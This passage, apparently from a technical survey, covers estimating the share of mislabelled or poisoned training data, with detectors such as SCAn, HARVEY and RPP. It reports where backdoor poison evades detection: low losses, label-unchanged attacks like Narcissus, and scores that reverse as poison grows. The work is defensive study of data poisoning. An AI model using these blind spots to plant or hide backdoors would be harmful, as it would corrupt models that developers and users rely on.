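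A developer who knows the smoothness s but not the poisoned share ε can use Lepski's method in reverse, keeping the narrowest window whose estimate agrees with those of all wider windows. A developer who knows ε but not s can keep the widest window whose estimate agrees with those of all narrower ones. In each case, not knowing the other quantity increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. If both are unknown, Liu and Gao show that no method can achieve an error that shrinks at a rate set by n, ε and the unknown smoothness. A narrow peak in the data might be a real feature of a rough clean density or poison added to a smooth one. If the poison's own density is smooth, the developer can adapt to both unknowns, but an attacker has no reason to keep it smooth.

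### Why the accuracy is hard to state

The guarantee 3f(α) depends on the true share, so a developer who doesn't know the share can't calculate it. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give a simple example of the problem. Suppose 10% of a long series of yes-or-no observations are "yes". The clean process may produce "yes" 10% of the time, with no corruption, or it may never produce "yes", with 10% of the observations corrupted. Both explanations predict the same data, so unless the developer can rule out a share of 10%, a valid confidence interval for the clean rate must include both 0 and 10%, however many observations there are.

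For a normal mean, more data does help, but very slowly. Luo and Gao require an interval to contain θ with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for every share up to 5% and every Q. They prove that the shortest such interval has a length of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

whereas a developer who knows ε can achieve

1/√n + ε.

Ignoring constants, these come to about 0.27 and 0.001 with a million samples and no corruption. Halving the first would take 10²⁴ samples, while halving the second would take four million.

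The data in this comparison are perfectly clean. The interval is long because the developer can't rule out corruption. Suppose a million scores come from N(0,1). Could the clean mean really be 0.02, with 5% of the scores corrupted? For that, 0.95·N(0.02,1) + 0.05·Q would have to look like N(0,1). Writing φ for the density of N(0,1), the necessary density for Q is

q(x) = 20·φ(x) − 19·φ(x − 0.02).

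This is positive for every score below about 2.57. Above that it is negative, which is impossible for a density, so the attacker has to set it to zero there and adjust the rest very slightly. As a result, the corrupted dataset will have about 1,369 scores above 3 on average, compared with 1,350 in a clean one. That count has a standard deviation of 37, so the difference is hard to detect. Other tests do little better, and a valid 95% interval must include 0.02 more than half the time even when the data are clean. If the developer knew the data were clean, 0.02 would be 20 standard errors from the estimate.

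Corruption in Huber's model can add high scores but can't remove them, so the evidence against a higher clean mean is a shortage of very high scores. The rate is slow because the highest of n normal scores grows only in proportion to √(log n).

### The value of a known ceiling

The comparison of 0.27 with 0.001 exaggerates the cost, because the omitted constants include the 5% ceiling. Luo and Gao also give a formula that keeps track of the ceiling, c. With no corruption, the length is of order

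1/√n + c/√(log(nc² + e)),

where e ≈ 2.718. For a million samples, this is 0.019 with a ceiling of 5%, 0.006 with 1% and 0.002 with 0.1%. The first figure agrees well with the example above, where a shift of 0.02 was undetectable. Once the ceiling is down to about 1/√n, or a thousand samples in a million, not knowing the exact share costs almost nothing.

Records of where the data came from can sometimes establish this ceiling, though the data alone can't. If an untrusted supplier provided 1% of the dataset and the developer trusts the rest, the ceiling is 1%.

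The simplest way to use a ceiling is to assume that the share of corrupted samples equals it. Corruption of 5% can move the median by at most 0.066, so with a million samples an interval of total length 0.14 around the median is valid. Luo and Gao's basic adaptive interval, designed for the best long-run rate, would be about 0.9 long on the same clean data. It becomes shorter than the first interval only at sample sizes far beyond any real dataset.

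### When more data does not help

The slow improvement for normal data depends on their thin tails. Laplace data have a density proportional to exp(−|x − θ|), which falls more slowly. If the clean mean moves from 0 to r, the density rises by a factor of at most eʳ at any point. For r up to 0.051, this factor is no more than 20/19, so the formula for Q never becomes negative and 5% corruption can hide the shift completely. The interval therefore never shrinks below a fixed length, even with unlimited clean data. The same is true for distributions with heavier tails. When the share is known, the tails hardly matter, and the interval's length is of order 1/√n + ε for both normal and Laplace data.

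Luo and Gao find two other conditions under which the interval stops shrinking. One is that the developer doesn't know the exact standard deviation, even if they know it to within a factor of two. A shortage of extreme scores then no longer rules out a higher mean, because a slightly narrower clean distribution would also have fewer of them.

Some attackers can remove clean samples as well as add bad ones. By replacing 5% of the data, such an attacker can make scores from N(0.125,1) look exactly like scores from N(0,1). An adaptive adversary can do this, so the slow rate for normal data is optimistic when the attacker can edit the dataset.

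### Many dimensions and partly controlled noise

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the theory to a normal mean in d dimensions, where the confidence interval becomes a region. Its smallest possible diameter is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The method that achieves this takes exponential time because it has to check every direction. For algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a diameter of order 1/√m requires either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows like d raised to a multiple of m. Halving the diameter therefore raises this number of samples to roughly its fourth power. They also give an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. Fast algorithms that don't know ε can still estimate the mean itself with the optimal error of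 order √(d/n) + ε.

Not knowing the share lengthens the confidence interval less when the attacker can't control the measurement noise, as in the mean-shift model. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, show that the shortest possible interval on clean data then has length of order n^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million samples. If the standard deviation is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.18. In their example, a few cells of the wrong type get into a laboratory sample, but the sequencing machine measures every cell properly.

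To get the shorter interval, a developer has to assume in advance that only the means have shifted. Wang and colleagues prove that any interval valid under Huber's model is longer than necessary in that case. They recommend Huber's model for analysts who see only the finished data and don't know how it was corrupted. Most developers who collect text from the web are in that position.

### Counts and labels

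Grouping yes-or-no observations can reduce the penalty for not knowing the share. Suppose each source supplies m observations, and corruption affects whole sources rather than single observations. The number of "yes" answers from a clean source then follows a binomial distribution, which is close to normal for large m. Cho and colleagues show that for rates well away from 0 and 1, the interval length is about 1/√m times the length for a normal mean, plus a term of order 1/m.

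Extreme rates are also easier to estimate. If all of 10,000 single observations are "no" and fewer than half are corrupted, the clean rate is at most about 0.15% with 95% confidence, because corruption can't have removed any clean "yes". But in a random network where corrupted members control all their own links, the confidence interval can't get shorter as the corrupted share falls.

Regression is an exception, because not knowing the share lengthens the confidence interval by at most a constant factor. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies responses y = bx + z, where x is an input and a share ε of the noise terms z come from an arbitrary distribution Q. The inputs are clean, and the corruption is independent of them. To test a candidate value of b, the method multiplies each x by the sign of its residual y − bx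 and averages the results. At the true b, the residuals are the noise terms, which are independent of x, so if x is symmetric around zero, the average is close to zero whatever Q is. The interval consists of all candidates whose average is within C/√n of zero, where n is the number of samples and C doesn't depend on ε.

The interval's length is of order 1/[(1 − ε)√n], so 50% corruption only doubles it. Xie and colleagues extend the method to many inputs. In simulations with up to 80% corruption, their intervals contained the true coefficient more than 95% of the time.

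Careless errors may satisfy these conditions, but a backdoor doesn't, because the attacker changes the response precisely when the input contains the trigger. Xie and colleagues show that the interval stops shrinking if the corruption depends on the inputs or alters them. For example, clean data with b = 0 can have the same distribution as data with b = 0.07 in which 40% of the responses are corrupted.

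### Plugging in an estimated share

Wang and colleagues reject putting an estimate of ε into an error formula that assumes ε is known, because the data don't determine ε and existing estimators rely on extra assumptions about the corruption.

The earlier example shows how badly an interval based on the estimated share can fail. Suppose the clean mean is 0.02, and the attacker corrupts 5% of a million scores so that the whole dataset looks like N(0,1). The estimated share will be close to zero. With ε = 0, the formula for the median gives a margin of 0.0035 around a median close to 0, so the "95%" interval almost never contains the true mean. The median is off by only about 0.02, well within the error that 5% corruption can cause.

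An estimated share can still help a developer choose a filter setting or decide which source to inspect first, but a small trusted sample is more useful for an error guarantee. A thousand scores known to be clean give an ordinary 95% interval of length 0.12, slightly shorter than the cautious median interval of 0.14 from a million suspect ones. Testing a trained model on trusted examples also measures its error rate without an estimate of ε. But the result applies only to inputs like those in the trusted sample, and those are unlikely to include a backdoor trigger.

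## Controlled experiments with random label errors

To check a method's estimate, researchers need a dataset whose true share of wrong labels they know, and they usually make one themselves. They take labels they trust, flip a random fraction of them, and record which ones they flipped. They give the method only the altered dataset, then compare its estimate with the fraction they flipped and check the samples it flags against their record.

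The fraction of labels that researchers flip can differ from the fraction that are wrong, because the original labels may contain errors. If 10% of the original preferences were wrong and the researchers flip 20% at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the final share of wrong labels is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. A method that correctly reports 26% would appear to be off by six percentage points when compared with the 20% that were flipped.

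### Mixtures fitted to training losses

Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions, so partway through training a wrong label often has a higher loss than a correct one. In 2019, Eric Arazo and colleagues used EM to fit a mixture of two beta distributions to the losses of all training samples. DivideMix (2020) uses two normal distributions instead. In both methods, the weight of the high-loss component is an estimate of the share of wrong labels. DivideMix trains two networks side by side, and after each pass through the data, each network uses the fit to select the labels that the other will train on (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*). The remaining images stay in training without their labels.

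This method uses the loss as the suspicion score, as in the earlier example, so it works only if wrong labels have high losses. However, hard images with correct labels also have high losses, and wrong labels have low losses once the network has learned them.

Pickler and colleagues measured how well the loss at the end of training separates wrong labels from correct ones. They told each detector the true share of wrong labels, had it flag that fraction of the samples, and counted the wrong labels it missed. With 20% of labels wrong, flagging at random would miss 80% of the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss-based detector missed 9% when the wrong labels were spread over all classes and 13% when each class was confused with only one other. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it missed 13% and 49%, respectively. Consistently confusing one class with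 another creates a pattern that the network learns.

### NBAM and the flipped trucks

NBAM, the method of Leeney and colleagues, is the three-output network described earlier, with a clean prediction p, a distribution q of corrupted labels and a corruption rate π for each input. It does not rely on wrong labels having high losses.

Their first test was a regression problem with known answers. Clean responses followed a wavy curve, corrupted ones came from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the probability of corruption rose with the input, averaging 25%. NBAM recovered all three functions closely and correctly classified 96.7% of the samples as clean or corrupted, whereas calling every sample clean would have been right 75% of the time. The conditions were about as favourable as possible, because the model for corrupted responses was a normal distribution, like the real one, and training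 drew new samples at each of its 20,000 steps, which made the data practically unlimited.

The second test used 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. Leeney and colleagues relabelled a fraction of the trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, cats as dogs and deer as horses, and left the other six classes alone. The fraction was not an input to NBAM, which used the same settings throughout. With 40% of the labels flipped in each affected class, the fitted rate was close to 40% for cats and deer, clearly raised for birds, low for trucks, and near zero for the untouched classes. Since four of the ten classes had 40% of their labels flipped, the true share across the dataset was 16%. If the fitted rate were 40% for three of those classes and zero for trucks, the estimated share would be 12%.

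NBAM could miss the trucks because single labels fit more than one explanation, as with the emails labelled "spam" 70% of the time. The truck labels fit both a rate of 40% with a clean prediction of "truck" and a rate of zero with a clean prediction split 60 to 40 between "truck" and "automobile". If a network can represent both, the labels cannot determine which one it learns, so the good result for cats and deer must be partly due to the network's design and the course of training. The regression test avoided this ambiguity because its clean prediction was a single bell curve at each input, which cannot also fit a separate group of responses.

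For trucks, the distribution q put most of its weight on "automobile", so NBAM found which class the labels were flipped to but not how often. A low fitted rate is easy to misread. The paper itself cites trucks as an example of an unambiguous class that the method rightly leaves alone, although 40% of trucks were mislabeled.

When more than 50% of the labels are flipped, the data support the wrong answer, as in the earlier case of a source with 60% corrupted samples. If 60% of the cat images have the label "dog", a method that assumes most labels are right will treat all the cat images as unusual-looking dogs, 40% of which are mislabelled as cats. In the experiment with 60% pair flips, NBAM accordingly gave some of the flipped labels a low probability of corruption.

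The limit depends on how the wrong labels are spread across the classes. If 60% of labels are replaced by a class drawn at random from all ten, the correct label still appears on 46% of the images in a class, and each wrong label appears on only 6%. NBAM still separated clean from corrupted samples well in that case.

NBAM's classifier was more accurate than the alternatives even though the estimated error rate for one class was wrong. With 40% pair flips, it classified 81.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 78.4% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the best of the other robust losses. A method can therefore improve a model without measuring the corruption correctly, so an improved model is weak evidence that the estimated share is right.

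### A scaling parameter for flipped preferences

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the share of flipped preferences without using a separate indicator of whether each pair is flipped. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose reported order has low probability under the model, and these are often the flipped ones. The paper's variant, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each pair's influence by about aᵢ^γ, where aᵢ is the probability the model gives to the reported order and γ is a tuning parameter. At the default γ = 2, this factor is 0.81 for a pair with probability 0.9 and 0.01 for a pair with probability 0.1.

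If flipped pairs have almost no influence, the model is in effect fitted only to the clean part of the data, (1 − ε)P, which adds up to 1 − ε instead of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model by a scaling parameter ξ and find the best-fitting value. If ξ is 0.8, the estimated share of flipped pairs is 20%.

Suppose the model has learned the clean distribution exactly, with density p. The best scaling parameter is then the average of p^γ over the observed data, divided by its average over clean data. Since the data are a mixture of P and Q, this ratio is

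ξ = (1 − ε) + ε·r,

where r is the average of p^γ over corrupted samples divided by its average over clean ones. The estimated share is therefore ε(1 − r). It is correct only if r is close to zero, which means that corrupted samples must be very unlikely under the true clean model. Fujisawa and colleagues state this as an assumption.

The estimate is closer to the true share when people's real preferences are more one-sided. If careful annotators would choose one answer 95% of the time, r is 0.06 at γ = 2, and a true share of 10% gives an estimate of 9.4%. If they would choose it only 80% of the time, r is 0.31 and the estimate falls to 6.9%, because a flipped label often looks like a sincere minority preference.

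#### The printed formula

The paper gives the estimate as min{0, 1 − ξ̂}. Written in terms of the probabilities aᵢ, its formula for ξ̂ simplifies to

ξ̂ = mean(a) · mean(a^γ) / mean(a^(1+γ)).

Pairs with a high a also have a high a^γ, so the average of the product in the denominator is never smaller than the product of the averages in the numerator. ξ̂ therefore cannot exceed 1, so 1 − ξ̂ cannot be negative. As written, the "min" would make every estimate zero. The published estimates are positive, so "min" must be a mistake for "max".

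If every clean pair has the same probability and every flipped pair has a probability of zero, the formula returns ε exactly, whatever γ is. But any spread in the probabilities affects the estimate, even spread unrelated to errors. Suppose no labels are flipped, and the model gives half the reported orders a probability of 0.9 and the other half, where the answers are about equally good, 0.5. The estimated share is then 13% at γ = 2 and 22% at γ = 8. For a fixed set of probabilities, a higher γ never lowers the estimate.

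The spread matters because the formula approximates an integral over all possible pairs with an average over the observed ones. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarseness of this approximation in their training objective as one of the method's limitations.

#### Sentiment and dialogue

For the sentiment test, Fujisawa and colleagues had a language model continue the openings of film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two continuations was more positive. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 pairs, and trained on that set. The estimates were accurate up to a true share of 20% and then levelled off. Fujisawa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the estimate relies on the trained model, which gets slightly worse as more labels are flipped.

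They also varied γ at a true share of 40%. The last column of the table, the number of flips found, can be calculated from the other columns by multiplying the number of flagged pairs by the fraction of them that were really flipped.

| γ | Estimated share (true share 40%) | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 (default) | 24% | 93% | 55% |
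| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

A developer who knew that the share was 40% would choose γ = 6, but one who didn't could report anything from 24% to 44% and couldn't tell from the training data which figure was right. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that matching γ to the true share works best and that this share is usually unknown. The default still produced a better language model than the competing methods, but it missed almost half of the flips.

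The estimates were much better on dialogue. With between 0% and 40% of the labels flipped in a dataset of 42,500 training pairs of chatbot answers, the default setting estimated the share almost perfectly for two language models. The dataset is a curated version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which answers written by GPT-4 replaced the low-quality preferred ones. In many pairs, a stronger model therefore wrote one of the answers, and the model being trained could probably learn to recognise it. Flipped pairs would then be very unlikely under the clean model, as the method requires. Ordinary preference data have more pairs in which the two answers are similarly good, so the estimates that Fujisawa and colleagues also made for unaltered datasets may be less reliable.

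### Recovering an annotator's reliability

The convergence theorem for RE-PO, the preference method of Cao and colleagues, requires unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match the true preferences. With limited data, the estimate of an annotator's reliability is much less precise when the two answers in a pair are closely matched. For an annotator who is 90% reliable and has labelled 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if one answer in each pair has a true probability of 0.9 of being preferred, and about 7.8 points if that probability is 0.6.

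The condition on the model is much harder to meet. In the earlier example, careful annotators would choose one answer 80% of the time, so a 90% reliable annotator chooses that answer 74% of the time. A model that assigns that answer the correct probability of 0.8 gives the correct reliability estimate of 90%. An overconfident model that assigns it 0.9 gives an estimate of 80%, which doubles the apparent rate of flips. An underconfident model that assigns it 0.7 gives an estimate of 100%, which implies that there are no flips. More data would not correct either error.

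Cao and colleagues tested the theorem with a language model of half a billion parameters. They treated each copy of a public preference dataset as the work of one annotator and added noise by flipping labels at random. One test used a single annotator whose labels they made increasingly noisy. Another added a second annotator, with unaltered labels, as a reference. In both tests, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the reference values. In the second, the estimate for the unaltered annotator stayed stable while the other fell.

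The reference values are themselves estimates, because Cao and colleagues used labels from the language model GPT-4o to define each annotator's true reliability. The experiment therefore shows that RE-PO can recover the rate of agreement with GPT-4o. Each simulated annotator also labelled an entire copy of the dataset, which few real annotators do.

When Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99 on MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 human annotators, most of the final reliability estimates moved closer to 1, although according to the theorem the starting value should make no difference. A group of annotators had clearly lower estimates at every starting value, so the estimates appear more dependable for ranking annotators than for measuring how reliable each one is. The likely cause of the shift is the update rule. By default, each batch of training data moves an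 annotator's estimate only 10% of the way towards that batch's average, so after an annotator has appeared in ten batches, the starting value still has 35% of the weight in the estimate.

### Pairs with no right answer

When two answers are equally good, the label is random, so it makes little sense to call it correct or flipped. Methods that allow only those two categories must still assign it to one. Suppose 30% of pairs are ties, no labels have been flipped, and the model predicts that annotators will report one particular order 90% of the time on every pair. They report it 78% of the time. Fitting a single reliability to this gives 85%, so the estimated share of flips is 15%, half the share of ties. A model that gave ties a probability of one half would have avoided this error.

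*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third option, "tie", to "clean" and "flip". It divides each pair between the three states according to the pair's DPO margin, which is positive when training has moved the model towards the reported order. The method standardises the margins by subtracting their recent average and dividing by their recent standard deviation. A high standardised margin counts as evidence for "clean", a low one for "flip", and one near zero for "tie". The method trains on clean pairs as usual and on flipped pairs in reverse, and for ties the loss discourages a strong preference either way.

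Cho and colleagues warn that the resulting weights are not calibrated probabilities and should not be used to audit the dataset. One reason is that standardising makes "low" mean "below average", and some pairs are below average even in a dataset with no flips. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, they added known flips and recorded the average weight of the "flip" state.

| Flips added | Average flip weight, all pairs | Flipped pairs | Other pairs |
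|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.265 | 0.074 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.336 | 0.179 | 0.354 |
| 20% | 0.417 | 0.401 | 0.421 |
| 30% | 0.470 | 0.554 | 0.434 |

The average flip weight over all pairs rises steadily with the number of flips, but that doesn't make it a reliable measure of the share. When 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs were flipped, the method gave higher weights to the wrong pairs, with the flipped ones receiving lower weights than the others.

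Cho and colleagues call the flips in this test "hard-pair" corruption without defining the term. In a separate test with 20% flips, flipped pairs had a higher average weight than the others, as they should (0.473 against 0.197). The average over all pairs was therefore 0.25, but the table gives 0.417 for the same rate of flips. Cho and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The tie state responded only weakly to ties. Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs in a dataset with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and applied a model trained on the original data. The average tie weight was 0.094 for the inserted ties and 0.084 for the other pairs. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the ties and 0.127 for the other pairs, although flip is the wrong category for a tie.

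Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained with PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with models trained by plain DPO, the highest of the six methods tested. RE-PO won 49.2%, which is no better than plain DPO, although Cao and colleagues had found clear gains from it in their own experiments. The ranking evidently depends on the setup, and these training results are weak evidence of which method would best estimate the share of wrong labels.

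### Random flips and human mistakes

The preference experiments with artificial flips chose which labels to flip at random, so an obvious preference was usually as likely to be flipped as a close one. Because the models assume the same thing, good results show that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold outside the experiments.

Human labeling mistakes are harder to detect than artificial ones, even when nobody intends to deceive. Pickler and colleagues tested their detectors on CIFAR-10 with artificial errors and on CIFAR-10N, which has the same images labeled by human annotators. They used the same network and again gave each detector the true share of wrong labels. Their most consistent detector averages the network's predictions over all of training and compares the assigned class with the highest-scoring other class.

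| Dataset | Source of errors | Wrong labels | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random, one class to one other | 20% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | random, spread over all classes | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | random, spread over all classes | 50% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10N | human annotators | 40% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10N | human annotators, labels combined | 9% | 23% |
| Clothing1M | real-world errors | 38% | 28% |
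| Food-101N | real-world errors | 19% | 35% |

Because each detector flagged as many samples as there were wrong labels, the last column is also the fraction of flagged samples that were correctly labelled. The low error rate in the combined labels probably explains part of the 23%, since the detector then has to separate fewer wrong labels from the same number of difficult images. But the detector missed about twice as large a share of human errors at a 40% error rate as of artificial errors at either 20% or 50%.

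A likely reason is that people mislabel images that are hard to recognise, and the network's predictions for those images are uncertain too. If it gives two classes equal probability, its prediction provides no evidence about which label is wrong. A random flip usually changes the label of a clear image, where the network's prediction contradicts the new label.

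## Controlled experiments with deliberate poisoning

Random label errors tend to have a high loss, so a mixture model fitted to the losses can pick out many of them. Backdoor samples often have a low loss instead. They all contain the trigger and have the label the attacker wants, so the link between trigger and label is one of the simplest rules in the dataset. A network often learns that rule early, before it can reliably classify ordinary images.

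### Poison with a low loss

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 10% of the images with an attack that blends a faint second picture into each one. After ordinary training, most of the poisoned images had a low loss.

This reverses the assumption behind the loss-based mixtures. Suppose 15% of clean images are hard to classify and have a high loss, while all poisoned images have a low loss. A mixture that treats the high-loss group as corrupted will estimate a share of 0.15·(1 − ε). The estimate is 15% when there is no poison and 13.5% when 10% of the dataset is poisoned, so it falls as the true share rises. Discarding the high-loss group then removes only clean images and raises the poisoned share from 10% to 11.6%.

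A defence called anti-backdoor learning flags the samples with the lowest loss. But Zhao and Wressnegger found that some clean images are also easy to learn, and their losses overlap with those of the poisoned images, so no fixed threshold separates the two. Their own method, HARVEY, is designed to widen the gap. It trains a new model on the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and makes that model unlearn the other half. After about ten rounds of reselecting and retraining, the model recognises the trigger and little else. HARVEY then flags every image whose label this model gives a probability above one half, so it doesn't require an assumed share of poisoned samples.

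Even so, the flagged set contained most of the clean images from the attacker's target class. With ten equal classes and 10% poison, that would bring the flagged share to nearly 20%. Zhao and Wressnegger therefore split the flagged set once more, using the model from the first round, which retains some of what it learned from clean images. The full procedure kept the attack's success rate below 2% in all their tests.

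Poisoned samples don't always have a low loss. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with their captions. They measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. Across 20 combinations of attack and model, the rule that treats low-loss samples as suspicious scored between 24% and 65%. In the worst cases, the poisoned images mostly had a higher loss than the clean ones. A likely reason is that CLIP's loss for an image depends on which other images are in the same training batch, which adds noise. A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore can't be sure whether to inspect the samples with the lowest loss or the highest.

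### A mixture within each class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021) avoided losses altogether in *Demon in the Variant*. Their detector, SCAn, looks at a trained network's internal representations of the images, one class at a time. If an attacker has put a trigger on pictures of other things and labelled them "airplane", the airplane class contains two groups: real airplanes and the relabelled pictures. SCAn uses EM to fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the class,

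(1 − π)·N(μ₁, S) + π·N(μ₂, S),

and compares its likelihood with that of a single normal distribution. A class is suspect if the second group improves the fit much more than it does in other classes.

The fitted weight π estimates the poisoned share within the class, and working within classes makes the poison easier to find. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If an attacker takes 500 images from other classes and relabels them as airplanes, those images make up 1% of the dataset but 9% of the airplane class. When a dataset has many classes, the poison can outnumber the clean images in the target class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so poisoning 5% of the dataset in the same way would make the target class 83% poisoned. A rule that treats the smaller group as the corrupted one would then flag the clean images.

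SCAn's main assumption is that the covariance S is the same in every class, so that airplanes vary around the typical airplane in the same way as cats vary around the typical cat. This lets SCAn learn S from a small clean dataset instead of estimating it for each class. If one class naturally has two distinct kinds of image, or varies more than the others, the second component can fit this natural variation instead of poison.

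Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SCAn on CIFAR-10 against twelve attacks with poisoned shares of 1% to 5%. For five attacks, SCAn identified the poisoned class and flagged between 90% and 100% of the poisoned images, with almost no false alarms. Counting those flags would give a good estimate, such as 4.8% for a true share of 5%. For the other seven attacks, SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class, so any estimate would have been zero or based on the wrong images.

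The failures included BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, and three of the four attacks that leave the labels unchanged. In such attacks, the altered images belong to the target class, so they probably don't form a clear second group within it. SCAn also missed an attack introduced in its own paper. Its estimates were therefore either close to the true share or useless, and a developer who saw no flags could not have known which.

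### From flags to a share

Many detectors don't fit a mixture at all and only flag suspicious samples. Suppose a detector flags a fraction s of the poisoned samples, its detection rate, and a fraction a of the clean ones, its false-alarm rate. In a dataset of n samples, it flags s·εn poisoned samples and a·(1 − ε)n clean ones. Dividing by n gives

flagged share = ε·s + (1 − ε)·a.

Solving for the poisoned share gives

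ε = (flagged share − a) / (s − a).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The same relation determined the EM estimate in the earlier example of a detector that flags 5% of clean documents.

The correction works well if the detection rate and the false-positive rate are both known. If they are 93.1% and 5.6%, a flagged share of 14.4% implies that 10% of the dataset is poisoned. But the detection rate depends on the attack, which the developer doesn't know. To measure how much this matters, *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors, including its own, on ten attacks, each with a success rate above 90%.

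Their detector, RPP, adds random noise to an image and records how much the network's predicted probabilities change. A trigger is usually robust to noise, so the predictions for poisoned images change less. Activation clustering, an older method, divides the network's internal representations into clusters and flags the suspicious ones. The table lists the measured rates on CIFAR-10 for these two detectors and for spectral signatures, the filter described at the start. BadNets relabels images that contain a simple trigger, while Narcissus, a subtler attack, leaves the labels unchanged. The last two columns follow from the formula, assuming both rates stay the same as the poisoned share changes.

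| Detector | Attack | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged share at ε = 1% | Flagged share at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | BadNets | 93.1% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Narcissus | 12.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Activation clustering | BadNets | 97.8% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Activation clustering | Narcissus | 9.3% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
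| RPP | BadNets | 98.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| RPP | Narcissus | 96.1% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 27.3% |

When the amount of Narcissus poison increases tenfold, the share of images that spectral signatures flags rises by only about a third of a percentage point. The share that activation clustering flags falls, because this detector flags clean images more often than poisoned ones. RPP flags nearly all the poisoned images in both the Narcissus and BadNets attacks, but it would flag a larger share of a dataset with 1% Narcissus poison than of one with 10% BadNets poison.

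The correction doesn't help when it is calibrated on the wrong attack. If a developer measures the rates of spectral signatures on BadNets and then inspects a dataset that contains Narcissus poison, the corrected estimate is 3.4% when the true share is 1%, and 3.7% when the true share is 10%.

Even if the attack were known, the estimate could be far off, because the correction divides by s − a, and a small difference magnifies any error in the false-alarm rate a. If the assumed false-alarm rate is too low by a small amount δ, the estimate is too high by about (1 − ε)·δ/(s − a). For spectral signatures and a poisoned share of 10%, an error of one percentage point in a shifts the estimate by about one point for BadNets and 25 points for Narcissus.

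These calculations also overstate how well spectral signatures can estimate the poisoned share. The standard version of the method removes one and a half times as many samples as the developer expects to be poisoned, so the size of the flagged set depends on the developer's guess and can't be used to check it.

#### False alarms that exceed their limit

RPP scores 100 clean images and sets its threshold so that about 5% of them fall below it. If the clean images in the training set behave like these 100, the expected false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most about 6%, which should make the correction more reliable. In the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the measured rate ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

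One likely reason is that the network trained on the images under inspection but not on the 100 reference images. Networks tend to make more stable predictions for images they have trained on, and RPP treats stability as a sign of poison. If a developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 6% and a detection rate of 96%, but the actual false-alarm rate was 19.6%, they would estimate that 15% of the dataset was poisoned even if it contained hardly any poison.

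The opposite error appeared when Lin and colleagues made one class 200 times larger than each of the others. Activation clustering then flagged no images, poisoned or clean, although the BadNets backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues argue that methods that look for unusual groups fail in this way because the large class dominates the statistics and the small ones contribute mostly noise.

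### A score that reverses

A detector's rates can also depend on the poisoned share. Huang and colleagues tested several scores that compare an image's representation with those of its nearest neighbours, including local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The AUC of local intrinsic dimensionality for the same trigger at different poisoned shares was as follows.

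| Poisoned share | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.29% |
| 0.1% | 69.82% |
| 1% | 0.29% |
| 5% | 0.01% |

An AUC near zero means the score separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Batch size explains the reversal. The detector examined images in random batches of 2,048 and used each image's 16 nearest neighbours within the batch. At a share of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image has only clean neighbours. At 1%, a batch contains about 20, enough for all 16 neighbours of a poisoned image to be poisoned too.

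Suppose a developer flags every image that looks more suspicious than 99% of clean ones. If this catches all the poison when 0.01% of images are poisoned but none of it when 1% are, the flagged share falls from 1.01% to 0.99% even though the poisoned share is a hundred times larger. Reversing the score would fix the second case but ruin the first, so the developer needs to know roughly what the poisoned share is before using the detector to estimate it.

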